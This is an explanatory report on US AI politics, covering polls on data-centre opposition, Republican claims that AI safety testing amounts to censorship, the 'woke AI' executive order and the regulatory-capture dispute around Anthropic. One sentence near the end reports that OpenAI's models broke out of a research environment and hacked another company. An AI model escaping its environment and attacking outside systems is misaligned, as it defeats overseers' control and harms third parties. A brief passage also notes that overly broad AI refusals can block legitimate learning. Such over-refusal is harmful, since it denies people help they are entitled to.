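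The rises among Democrats (12 points) and Republicans (15 points) both exceed their margins of error, which are about 7 and 8 points even if the two surveys are treated as separate samples. Independents barely moved, but there were only about 160 of them, so their margin of error is about 14 points. The party gap was 18 points in the spring and 15 in the summer. The Republican majority is thin, at 54% with a margin of error of 5 to 6 points.

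In the same four months, opinion of AI as a whole hardly changed. The share of people expecting it to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. If a worldview hostile to AI had been spreading, that share should have risen too. More likely, something about data centres in particular changed people's minds, such as news of local disputes, rising bills or campaigns by politicians, though two surveys can't show which.

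Opposition to local data centres also has little to do with whether people use AI. In the summer, 60% of heavy users and 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month opposed one. The two groups differed much more on AI's effect on the country, which 29% of heavy users and 54% of non-users expected to be negative. Sun's account predicts that use would matter little to opposition, because AI populists don't care whether the tools are useful. But ordinary worries about bills or land would produce the same result, since a data centre affects nearby residents whether or not they use AI.

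Annenberg's spring survey gives a rough limit on how much of the opposition worry about bills can explain. It found that 38% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, while 49% opposed local data centres. Even if everyone who was worried about bills was an opponent, that would leave 11% of adults who opposed data centres for some other reason:

(48.9 − 37.7) / 48.9 ≈ 0.23

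So at least 23% of opponents did not expect higher utility costs. The true share is probably larger, because some people who worried about bills must have supported data centres or had no opinion. In the summer, 54% of Republicans opposed local data centres but only 37% expected AI to harm the environment, so at least 31% of Republican opponents had some other motive. The minimum for Democrats was 16%.

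The remaining opponents aren't necessarily hostile to elites. They might object to noise, water use or the loss of farmland, which Annenberg did not ask about. Its question also doesn't mention AI, and many people would oppose any large building in their area.

Some anecdotal evidence supports Sun. At a planning meeting, the Indiana councilman told residents that the data centre would create 300 jobs over three years, and they kept booing. Sun also reports that people in the AI industry think local bans on data centres are futile because companies will build elsewhere, but argues that this misses the point for residents who have no other way to influence AI. A pollster could test Sun's view by asking opponents whether they would accept a data centre whose owner paid for its own power supply and cut local bills. Those who still said no would better fit the label "AI populist".

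### Trump voters and the Institute for Family Studies

The closest thing to a direct poll on AI populism is a survey of almost 6,200 voters that Toscano and Lyman Stone (not Daniel Stone) ran for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They showed respondents five statements about AI by public figures, in random order and without naming the speakers.

| Speaker | Statement, in brief | Agree |
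|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral judgement | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and for a rich and powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The US should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

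Hawley's statement is close to Sun's definition of AI populism, and it was more popular than any of the three pro-industry statements, though fewer than half of voters agreed with it. It combines claims about workers, liberty, elites and national ideals, so some people may have agreed only because they were worried about jobs. The Pope's statement was more popular, but in it the Pope asks AI developers to behave well without accusing them of anything, so there is little to disagree with.

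These figures cover all voters, so they don't show how many Trump voters agreed with Hawley. Hiding the names made the comparison fairer, but nobody knows as a result whether Hawley's name would have won over Republicans or put off Democrats.

Toscano and Stone also ran a voting experiment. They told each respondent about one Democratic or Republican candidate's position on AI and asked whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies legally liable for harm to children.

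In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, while in the states where he did worst, they preferred such candidates. Distrust of technology billionaires can't easily explain this difference, since the billionaires are the same in every state. A simpler explanation is that Republicans want the rules made by a government their own party controls, which means the state government in Tennessee and the federal government in California.

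Democrats strongly opposed candidates who wanted faster permits for the power plants that supply data centres, while Republicans had mixed views. Toscano and Stone suggested in January that Republicans might change their minds if their energy bills went up. Consistent with this, Annenberg's figures show Republican opposition to data centres rising sharply over the following months, but they don't show that bills were the reason.

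The Institute for Family Studies had publicly warned against preemption several times before the survey. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as they could, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. The bigger problem is that the institute presented the results too broadly. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* claims that these voters will oppose Republican candidates who push policies to speed up AI. The full report supports this for preemption, but it found at most "extremely modest" effects for data centre permits.

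### Left and right versions

Left-wing and right-wing critics both describe AI as a project of the powerful, but they disagree about what the powerful are doing wrong and what to do about it.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Who the elite is | Billionaires and owners of capital | Technology companies and their allies in Washington |
| What it is accused of | Keeping the gains from automation and leaving workers with the costs | Undermining workers, families and children, and taking power from the states |
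| What should be done | Tax the gains and share them out | Make companies liable for harm and let states regulate them |

*The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* makes a version of the left-wing case. It argues that since about 1980 the elites of English-speaking countries have taken most of the benefits of economic change, so ordinary people have no reason to believe promises about AI. It calls for shorter working weeks, windfall taxes on AI profits, some form of guaranteed income and partial public ownership of AI companies. It also accuses elites of profiting from mass migration and of using the language of diversity as cover for their own interests, complaints heard more often on the right.

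Right-wing distrust of AI elites focuses more on children. In the survey by Toscano and Stone, about 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, with strong support among both Trump and Harris voters. Liability appeals to people who oppose higher taxes or public ownership.

Left and right may disagree most about whether the state can be trusted to act. Daniel Stone found that British voters who had left the Labour Party were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. Among those who had left, voters who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, and those who did not tended to move to Reform. People who trust the state can ask it to tax and regulate AI companies, while people who count officials as part of the elite will want remedies that rely less on officials, such as a right for parents to sue.

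## How the fight over online censorship reached AI safety

Republican politicians who don't want officials to have power over AI often point to an earlier dispute about social media. Around the 2020 election and during the pandemic, federal officials were in contact with the large platforms about posts the officials considered false. Republicans in Congress called this censorship, and from 2024 they made the same accusation against the federal bodies that test AI models.

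### From social media posts to AI models

The House version of the argument is in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report that the staff of a Republican-led Judiciary subcommittee published on 18 December 2024. The report starts with what it says was pressure from the Biden administration on social media companies to remove posts. It treats federal guidance telling AI developers to reduce bias and "algorithmic discrimination" as more of the same pressure. It then extends the argument to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

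Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who took part in the investigation, still uses this argument. *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026) quotes the staff's claim that AI companies "raced to comply", even letting the government "inspect new AI models before they are released to the public". The staff thus put pre-release testing in the same category as requests to delete posts.

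Ten months earlier, in a February 2024 report, the same subcommittee had accused the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, of paying for AI tools that could censor social media posts. By December, its staff were arguing that officials were also trying to control what AI itself could say. This turned a dispute about social media platforms into one about AI developers.

Views in the House differed. The bipartisan House task force, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, had published its recommendations on 17 December, the day before the staff report. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses to them.

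### The Senate committee's warning

*The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a late 2025 report from the Senate Commerce Committee under its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, makes a more careful case because it relies on the history of one agency. In 2018 both chambers of Congress voted unanimously to create the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to protect government networks and infrastructure such as power grids, and Trump signed the law. Within two years CISA staff were meeting social media companies about election falsehoods and passing complaints about particular posts on to the platforms, a practice known as "switchboarding". Their work later covered "malinformation", which CISA defined as factual information used out of context to mislead or harm.

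The committee warns that an AI agency could go the same way. Congress could give it a narrow security task with support from both parties, and its staff could later decide that speech was part of security. The argument assumes that agencies sometimes outgrow their purpose, which is hard to deny, but not that the AI Safety Institute has censored anything.

There is evidence that the Biden administration pressured platforms to remove content, but less evidence that CISA in particular dictated their decisions. The committee cites a Reuters report from August 2024 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the administration had pressured the company to censor posts about COVID-19. However, Meta told the committee that its moderation decisions "are our own". Google denied that it partnered with CISA on moderation, and Reddit said its few contacts with the agency never concerned content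 on Reddit.

The committee's evidence on AI is uneven. Its best evidence is that the government broadened the meaning of "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, the term traditionally means attacking a computer system, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses hackers could use. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI widened it to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs from an AI system". The AI Safety Institute used the same words in draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, a subject that mostly concerns weapons and cyberattacks. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI also put "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" under a single heading, grouping bomb recipes with insults, and listed harmful bias and misinformation as further risks.

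The committee has weaker evidence for its claim that the administration "required" companies to undergo a NIST testing programme called ARIA. The companies had signed a voluntary pledge. One document the committee cites is the press release about the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but a signed agreement is poor evidence of compulsion unless the companies feared the consequences of refusing.

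Other examples hardly concern censorship. Under a heading about "Plans to Censor AI", the committee discusses two memos from the Department of Homeland Security that set up a forum for the department's lawyers to discuss new technology. A year after the first memo, the forum had not met. The committee complains that the first memo doesn't mention the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The committee also cites a Berkeley project that tested how well language models could measure income inequality and the representation of race in stories. The project received support through a federal programme that gives researchers computing power. Measuring how stories portray race doesn't restrict what anyone can write or what any chatbot can answer.

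The committee partly admits that it is making a forecast. It writes that the Biden administration "stopped short of fully implementing its agenda on AI" at Homeland Security and that a censorship regime for AI "may have been only a matter of time". It wants Congress to pass protections for speech before any new federal AI regulation, and to apply them to the AI Safety Institute's successor as well. Trump's own appointees were running that body by then, so Cruz's committee was applying its warning consistently, whichever party was in office.

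### Renaming the AI Safety Institute

The Trump administration had already acted on part of this argument. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

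The list of duties that followed departed much less from the past. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers, lead evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". FedScoop, which covers government technology, judged that the body's main role was more or less unchanged. Lutnick had rejected the word "safety" but kept the kind of arrangement that House staff had described as part of a pattern of censorship less than six months earlier.

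That is good evidence that tests for dangerous abilities can be separated from rules about speech, since an administration openly hostile to speech rules wanted to keep the tests. But the separation isn't perfect. CAISI must also look for "malign foreign influence" from the use of rival countries' AI systems. According to the Senate committee, CISA's work on domestic posts grew out of a task force set up to counter foreign influence. Anyone who accepts the committee's theory about how agencies drift has the most reason to watch this duty.

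In July the administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A former official objected in Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) that removing subjects this way would "almost certainly introduce biases".

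### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on the AI that the federal government buys. It calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", though AI safety researchers usually use "existential threat" for threats to humanity's survival. The order gives three examples without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, and a third said that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

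Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

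The last clause makes the order milder than its title. A company can keep a point of view in its model if it discloses it, for example by publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything. The order also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But the contract terms are harsher. If a company breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, an agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for the cost of removing the model.

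The White House budget office turned this into instructions for agencies. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and to let staff report AI answers that break the principles. He repeated the neutrality principle almost word for word but left out "such as DEI", so as written it covers dogmas of any kind. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to include the terms in all new orders for language models.

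Vought's memo separates AI safety testing from the dispute over censorship, which the House staff had not done. It doesn't apply when agencies develop general standards for testing AI, such as methods for "evaluating or red-teaming AI capabilities". But the two subjects meet again when an agency checks a model's neutrality. The agency can ask what a company's safety filters block, which changes it made to satisfy foreign governments (European speech rules would count), and how it scored on tests of political bias. It can also ask about red-teaming "to protect against incidents of bias in generated output". The Senate committee had complained about this use of "red-teaming" under Biden.

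### Whether the order steers what models say

Civil rights groups responded immediately. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs the technology centre of The Leadership Conference (2025), a coalition of these groups, said "There is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for people. In WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government*, which covers the charge that the order encourages companies to censor their chatbots, she predicted a "massive influence" on the industry. Critics worry that companies will drop years of work on racial and gender bias.

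In a news story carried by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that the order rules out a list of left-leaning ideas, including systemic racism and unconscious bias, but no right-leaning ones. He suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke", a label that itself expresses a point of view. Vought's shorter wording partly addresses his objection, but the list remains in the order that the memo implements.

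Lawyers disagree about whether the "Woke AI" executive order violates the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) relays law professor Alan Rozenshtein's question of whether the order is a lawful use of the government's power to choose what it buys or a violation of free speech. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought a conflict with the First Amendment unlikely because the order doesn't regulate how models are made or used. It added that the order contradicted the administration's own view that government should stay out of decisions about speech.

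The order does aim to steer outputs, as its critics charge, by changing what models say to federal employees. Its effect on what models say to everyone else depends on whether companies build a separate version for the government or adjust the one they sell to the public. Trump's order carries financial penalties, so it puts more pressure on companies than the voluntary NIST framework issued under Biden. But it applies only to federal contracts, while the framework addressed the whole industry.

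Republicans have since proposed a rule that could restrain officials of both parties. Rep. Harriet Hageman's office says in *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to stop federal agencies from coercing AI providers to alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. Her bill would let citizens sue officials who use AI to violate their right to free speech. Read literally, the White House's request would protect a company from any federal official who threatened it over a chatbot's politics.

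### Which rules are about speech

It is useful to distinguish evaluations by whether a model's result would change if its answers had a different political slant. The slant of its answers on immigration makes no difference when evaluators measure how much it helps someone trying to make a pathogen, but it may be what they are grading when they measure "harmful bias".

| Measure | What it asks for | Is it about what a model says? |
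|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidance on generative AI, 2024 | Manage risks that include weapons instructions, hateful content, bias and misinformation | Mostly |
| Biden's definition of red-teaming, 2023 | Look for flaws, including discriminatory outputs and risks of misuse | Partly |
| CAISI's evaluations, 2025 | Measure abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons | No, but a developer may respond by adding refusals |
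| Trump's order on federal purchasing, 2025 | Keep hidden ideological judgements out of models sold to the government | Yes |

The House staff's argument fails for CAISI's kind of test, which measures a model without changing its public answers. A bad result can still lead a developer to add refusals, as the nerve-agent law imagined earlier would. Narrow refusals block only help with making a weapon, but overly broad ones do real harm, such as stopping a student from learning how vaccines work. Users have no easy way to tell whether a refusal is narrow or too broad.

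Work on AI bias and work on weapons risks did overlap in agencies and documents. NIST wrote the guidance on bias, housed the body that tested for weapons risks, and used the term "red-teaming" for both. A sceptical Republican could reasonably doubt that the same officials would keep the two apart.

### The free-speech case against AI rules

Greg Lukianoff made the strongest version of the case in February 2024, before the House staff had added AI testing to it. He heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonpartisan group that litigates free speech cases and was then challenging internet laws in New York and Utah. The R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* describes Republicans and Democrats bickering at the hearing where he testified, but members of both parties worried that a White House would pressure technology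 companies over speech.

Lukianoff (2024), in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, argues that knowledge comes from a slow, decentralised process in which many people test claims and discard the false ones. That process needs information to flow freely, including information that looks wrong or useless. He says AI could speed up this process, as the printing press did. If officials decide in the name of "safety" or "alignment" which questions a model may answer, a few people will make that choice for everyone.

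Lukianoff then argues that heavy regulation would probably leave only a handful of approved companies in the market. This would be a form of regulatory capture, which Trump's adviser David Sacks has since accused Anthropic of. Lukianoff thinks the few remaining models would share the biases of the experts who shaped them and, with no competitors to contradict them, would fill the world with "purported official facts that we can't actually trust". Even an honest, politically neutral testing rule that nobody intended as censorship could do the same damage if only the largest companies could afford to comply.

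The reply is strongest where mistakes can't be undone. Lukianoff's process works because people can correct false claims after publication, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. The case for letting every model answer every question is therefore weakest for the abilities that CAISI tests. His worry about the number of companies also depends on how much the rules would cost developers. Voluntary tests of a few of the most capable models would barely affect smaller developers, whereas a compulsory licence for every model might drive them out.

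Civil rights groups reply that leaving models alone isn't neutral, because models learn prejudice from their data. Lukianoff also thinks existing AI is biased, but he disagrees with these groups about which way it leans and whether competition or regulation is the better remedy.

Lukianoff applied his argument to Trump's order too. In a comment that the R Street Institute quoted, he said that having the government decide what the order's principles mean in practice "is where things always get hairy".

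### What people in Germany and the United States want from AI moderation

If the public had followed the politicians, Republicans would accept safety measures and reject attempts to reduce bias. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested a prediction close to this one with surveys from March 2024, nine months before the House staff published their report. They surveyed 1,756 Americans recruited through the online panel Prolific and 1,800 Germans from another online panel, with quotas for traits such as age and gender.

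Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important four aims were to them when choosing an AI service: accurate and reliable results, measures against "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content", efforts to reduce bias, and an "aspirational view of society" that encourages positive values.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch then estimated how much party and ideology added to these ratings. The party figures in the table are the extra points that supporters of the Democrats (in the US) or the Greens (in Germany) gave compared with everyone else. The ideology figures are the change in rating for each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale. For both, they held constant the other trait, along with age, gender, education, AI use and support for free speech. An asterisk marks a figure that chance could easily explain.

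| Aim | Average, US | Average, Germany | Party, both countries | Ideology, both countries | Party, US only | Ideology, US only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.04* | −0.05 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.16* | −0.04* |
| Less bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.21 | −0.10 | 0.05* | −0.11 |
| Aspirational portrayals | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.24 | −0.03* | 0.26 | 0.02* |

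Across the two countries, Democrats and Greens rated all four aims as more important than other people did. The gap was about as large for safety (0.23) as for reducing bias (0.21). But each ideological step to the right lowered the rating for reducing bias by 0.10 points and the rating for safety by only 0.05.

Among Americans alone, party made no clear difference to either rating once ideology was held constant, and ideology mattered clearly only for bias. Take a Democrat at point 2 on the ideology scale and a non-Democrat at point 6. The model predicts these gaps between them:

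- safety: 4 × 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.32 points
- less bias: 4 × 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.49 points

Safety divides Americans somewhat less than bias does, as one would expect, but both gaps are small on a 1-to-7 scale. The difference between the two ideology figures, 0.07, is about as large as its likely margin of error. Gender mattered more than politics, with American women rating safety 0.69 points higher than men did, more than twice the gap between those two imagined voters.

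In Germany party mattered for both aims. Green supporters gave safety 0.31 points more than other Germans did, and reducing bias 0.40 more.

In this survey, "safety" means limiting what AI produces, so it is closer to content moderation than to CAISI's tests. The survey also covered what people look for in a product. Someone may want a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests and still object to a law that requires it to.

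Earlier research on social media found a stronger link between valuing free speech and opposing moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch review studies in which most people support removing seriously harmful posts, but those who value free speech highly tend to resist moderation by companies or governments. Republican leaders had spent years calling platforms' decisions biased. Party is not the only division here either, and a 2024 study by Jang, Barrett and McGregor considers both ideology and anti-establishment beliefs in examining whom Americans hold responsible for online content.

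AI didn't fit this pattern in March 2024. Across the two countries, stronger supporters of free speech rated safety and reducing bias slightly higher (by 0.08 and 0.06 points respectively for each step on a seven-point scale). Among Americans, support for free speech made no difference to either rating. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think of a chatbot's answers as speech in the way they think of a person's post. If they are right, ordinary people had not made the connection between deleted posts and AI models that House staff readily made.

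Most of the political argument came after the survey, which nobody seems to have repeated. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, a year and a half after the House staff report, very few Republicans complained of too much AI regulation, but this is only indirect evidence of the argument's effect. A pollster could learn more by asking the same people about two proposals, one to test whether AI models can help make weapons and one to reduce bias in the models' answers, and telling half of them that a federal agency would run both.

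## The charge that safety rules serve AI companies, and whether voters believe it

Lukianoff's fear that heavy regulation would leave only a handful of approved AI companies is a version of an old complaint about regulatory capture. Capture happens when rules end up serving the firms they regulate, for example by keeping out smaller rivals. In a stock example, New York City limited the number of cabs, which protected existing licence holders. MTS Live's *taxi driver*, an essay on AI rules, likens the result to "a kind of heritable peerage". Since October 2025 David Sacks has accused Anthropic of trying to do something similar with AI.

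### How rules could favour large AI companies

Whether a safety rule favours large AI companies depends on how much of its cost is the same for every company. If safety testing costs $10 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train and 50% to the cost of one that took $20 million. A test that always uses 1% of the training budget adds 1% to both and gives neither company an advantage.

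In an exchange on the blog Strange Loop Canon, one writer put the cost of safety testing at about 0.1% of the cost of training a model, or about 1% after people at AI labs allowed for staff, complexity and delay. A critic replied that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does, so it slows the whole organisation and costs more. Neither said how much of the cost would be fixed, which is what matters for regulatory capture.

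A licence can shut out rivals even if it is cheap, because a company without one can't sell at all. Established companies have the lawyers and contacts to get through the process, and their advantage grows when the queue is longer or officials have more discretion.

Close ties between testers and labs are a different danger, because they can make rules too weak. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework that relied on mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead with a release if the centre missed its deadline, so a lab would benefit if CAISI were short of staff. The framework also relied on private assessors. The institute thought government assessment could be faster and more independent, since only about five labs were building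 the most advanced models.

A large company could gain from rules that are too heavy for its rivals or too light to constrain it. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting heavy rules, while some of its other critics, including AI safety advocates, accuse it of wanting light ones.

### Sacks against Anthropic

The dispute began with California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires leading AI developers to be more open about safety. Anthropic endorsed it, arguing that the choice was whether to develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that it was the only major lab to do so. Anthropic had also opposed a plan to block state AI rules for ten years.

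On 14 October 2025 Sacks, then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, replied to a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

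Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), saying he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about maximising the helpful uses of AI. He also wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). The statement also addressed the administration's complaints about "woke AI", which 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* treated as the main reason for it. The White House linked its claim that Anthropic wanted to control the market to a claim that it wanted to control speech.

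Almost everyone who took sides had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at an investment firm that holds a share of it. Elon Musk, who backed Sacks, ran a rival lab. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that Sacks had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere about the dangers. Even so, a rule proposed sincerely can still shut out competitors.

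The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", while Sacks noted that Amodei had not addressed the claim himself. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, described the exchange that followed. Amodei said that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while people elsewhere see it as a restraint on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. Sacks replied that any regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences, and that models would be held up awaiting approval while China went ahead. He thought Amodei considered the most advanced AI "too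 powerful to distribute", whereas he himself considered it "too powerful to centralize".

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that Congress make rules on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and the overall pace of development. Sacks again called this regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses were building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Yet the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for limits of their own on the same day as Amodei.

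### The version from the left

Critics on the left also say that AI companies want rules that suit them, but conclude that government should be stronger. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, warned in its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* that audits could entrench the industry and distract from deeper remedies. It wanted governments to make companies show that their systems do no harm, and to act against the largest firms' hold on the market. Unlike Sacks, who wants less testing, AI Now worries that governments will settle for testing alone.

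In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applied a similar argument to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September. He agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But he asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public.

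Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went much further in March 2026 with a bill that would halt the construction of AI data centres while the government arranged reviews of AI products. The bill would also give the public half of the largest AI companies through a national investment fund, so it is hard to describe as serving those companies. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* quoted Sanders's complaint about "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the technology's future.

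### What the proposed rules exempt

Sacks's argument about fixed costs is correct in general, but it counts for little if small companies don't have to comply. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework it published in June 2026, would cover a model only if it passed two tests:

- its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform
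- its developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt however powerful its model was. A hospital or bank that adapted a model for its own use would also be exempt, unless it had a very large AI business. Sacks said the November plan would burden such "small custom models," but the rules would not cover them if Congress kept the June thresholds.

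Earlier rules also exempted smaller companies. In his August post, which The Code archived, Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a lower limit, and he said Anthropic had objected to it. A company trying to burden smaller rivals would have favored the lower limit.

Safety rules for frontier AI affect few companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier AI systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A company that can raise that much can probably afford a safety test. Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributes this to the cost of computing.

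Sacks has a better case about competition among the firms that do have to comply. If compliance cost $10 million a year regardless of company size, a firm just above the threshold, with $500 million in revenue, would pay 2% of its revenue. Anthropic, whose revenue Kahn reported was running at $65 billion a year, would pay about 0.015%. But a 2% cost would rarely stop a growing firm from competing.

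Thresholds can also change. An agency that starts by regulating five companies may later want to cover fifty, and safety advocates already have a reason to ask for this. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. The exemptions that answer Sacks's charge leave those risks uncovered.

Amodei's own comparison gives Sacks some support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published with the framework, Amodei wanted AI regulated like aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration must approve aircraft. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. Certification may have helped to keep others out, though the cost of developing an airliner would deter most companies anyway. Kahn preferred to compare AI with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 despite its food safety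 rules, although large chains probably find those rules easier to follow. But a restaurant is cheap to open, so restaurants are a poor guide to an industry with five serious competitors.

### Who lobbied for the rules

The theory of regulatory capture predicts that large companies will support rules that keep out small ones. The evidence in 2025 was against it, since Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53. If the law had protected all the major labs from startups, the others would have had good reason to back it too.

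By late 2026 the large labs were closer to agreement on regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in August that he was open to mandatory testing before release and that independent federal auditing made "a lot of sense", according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Companies seeking regulatory capture would be expected to say this, but so would companies that had become frightened of their own products. In July OpenAI's models had broken out of a research environment and hacked another company, and Kahn reported that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause is some evidence that the fear was real, since companies seldom stop work just to look worried.

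The stronger evidence that Anthropic was protecting itself came from a draft bill it had circulated in Congress, which Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explained that labs could pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Even with that condition, evaluators would have an incentive to be lenient, because one who gives a harsh verdict may not be hired again.

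Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Anthropic's draft was weaker in several ways:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.
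- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead.
- State laws on advanced AI, including SB 53, would no longer apply, and the Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

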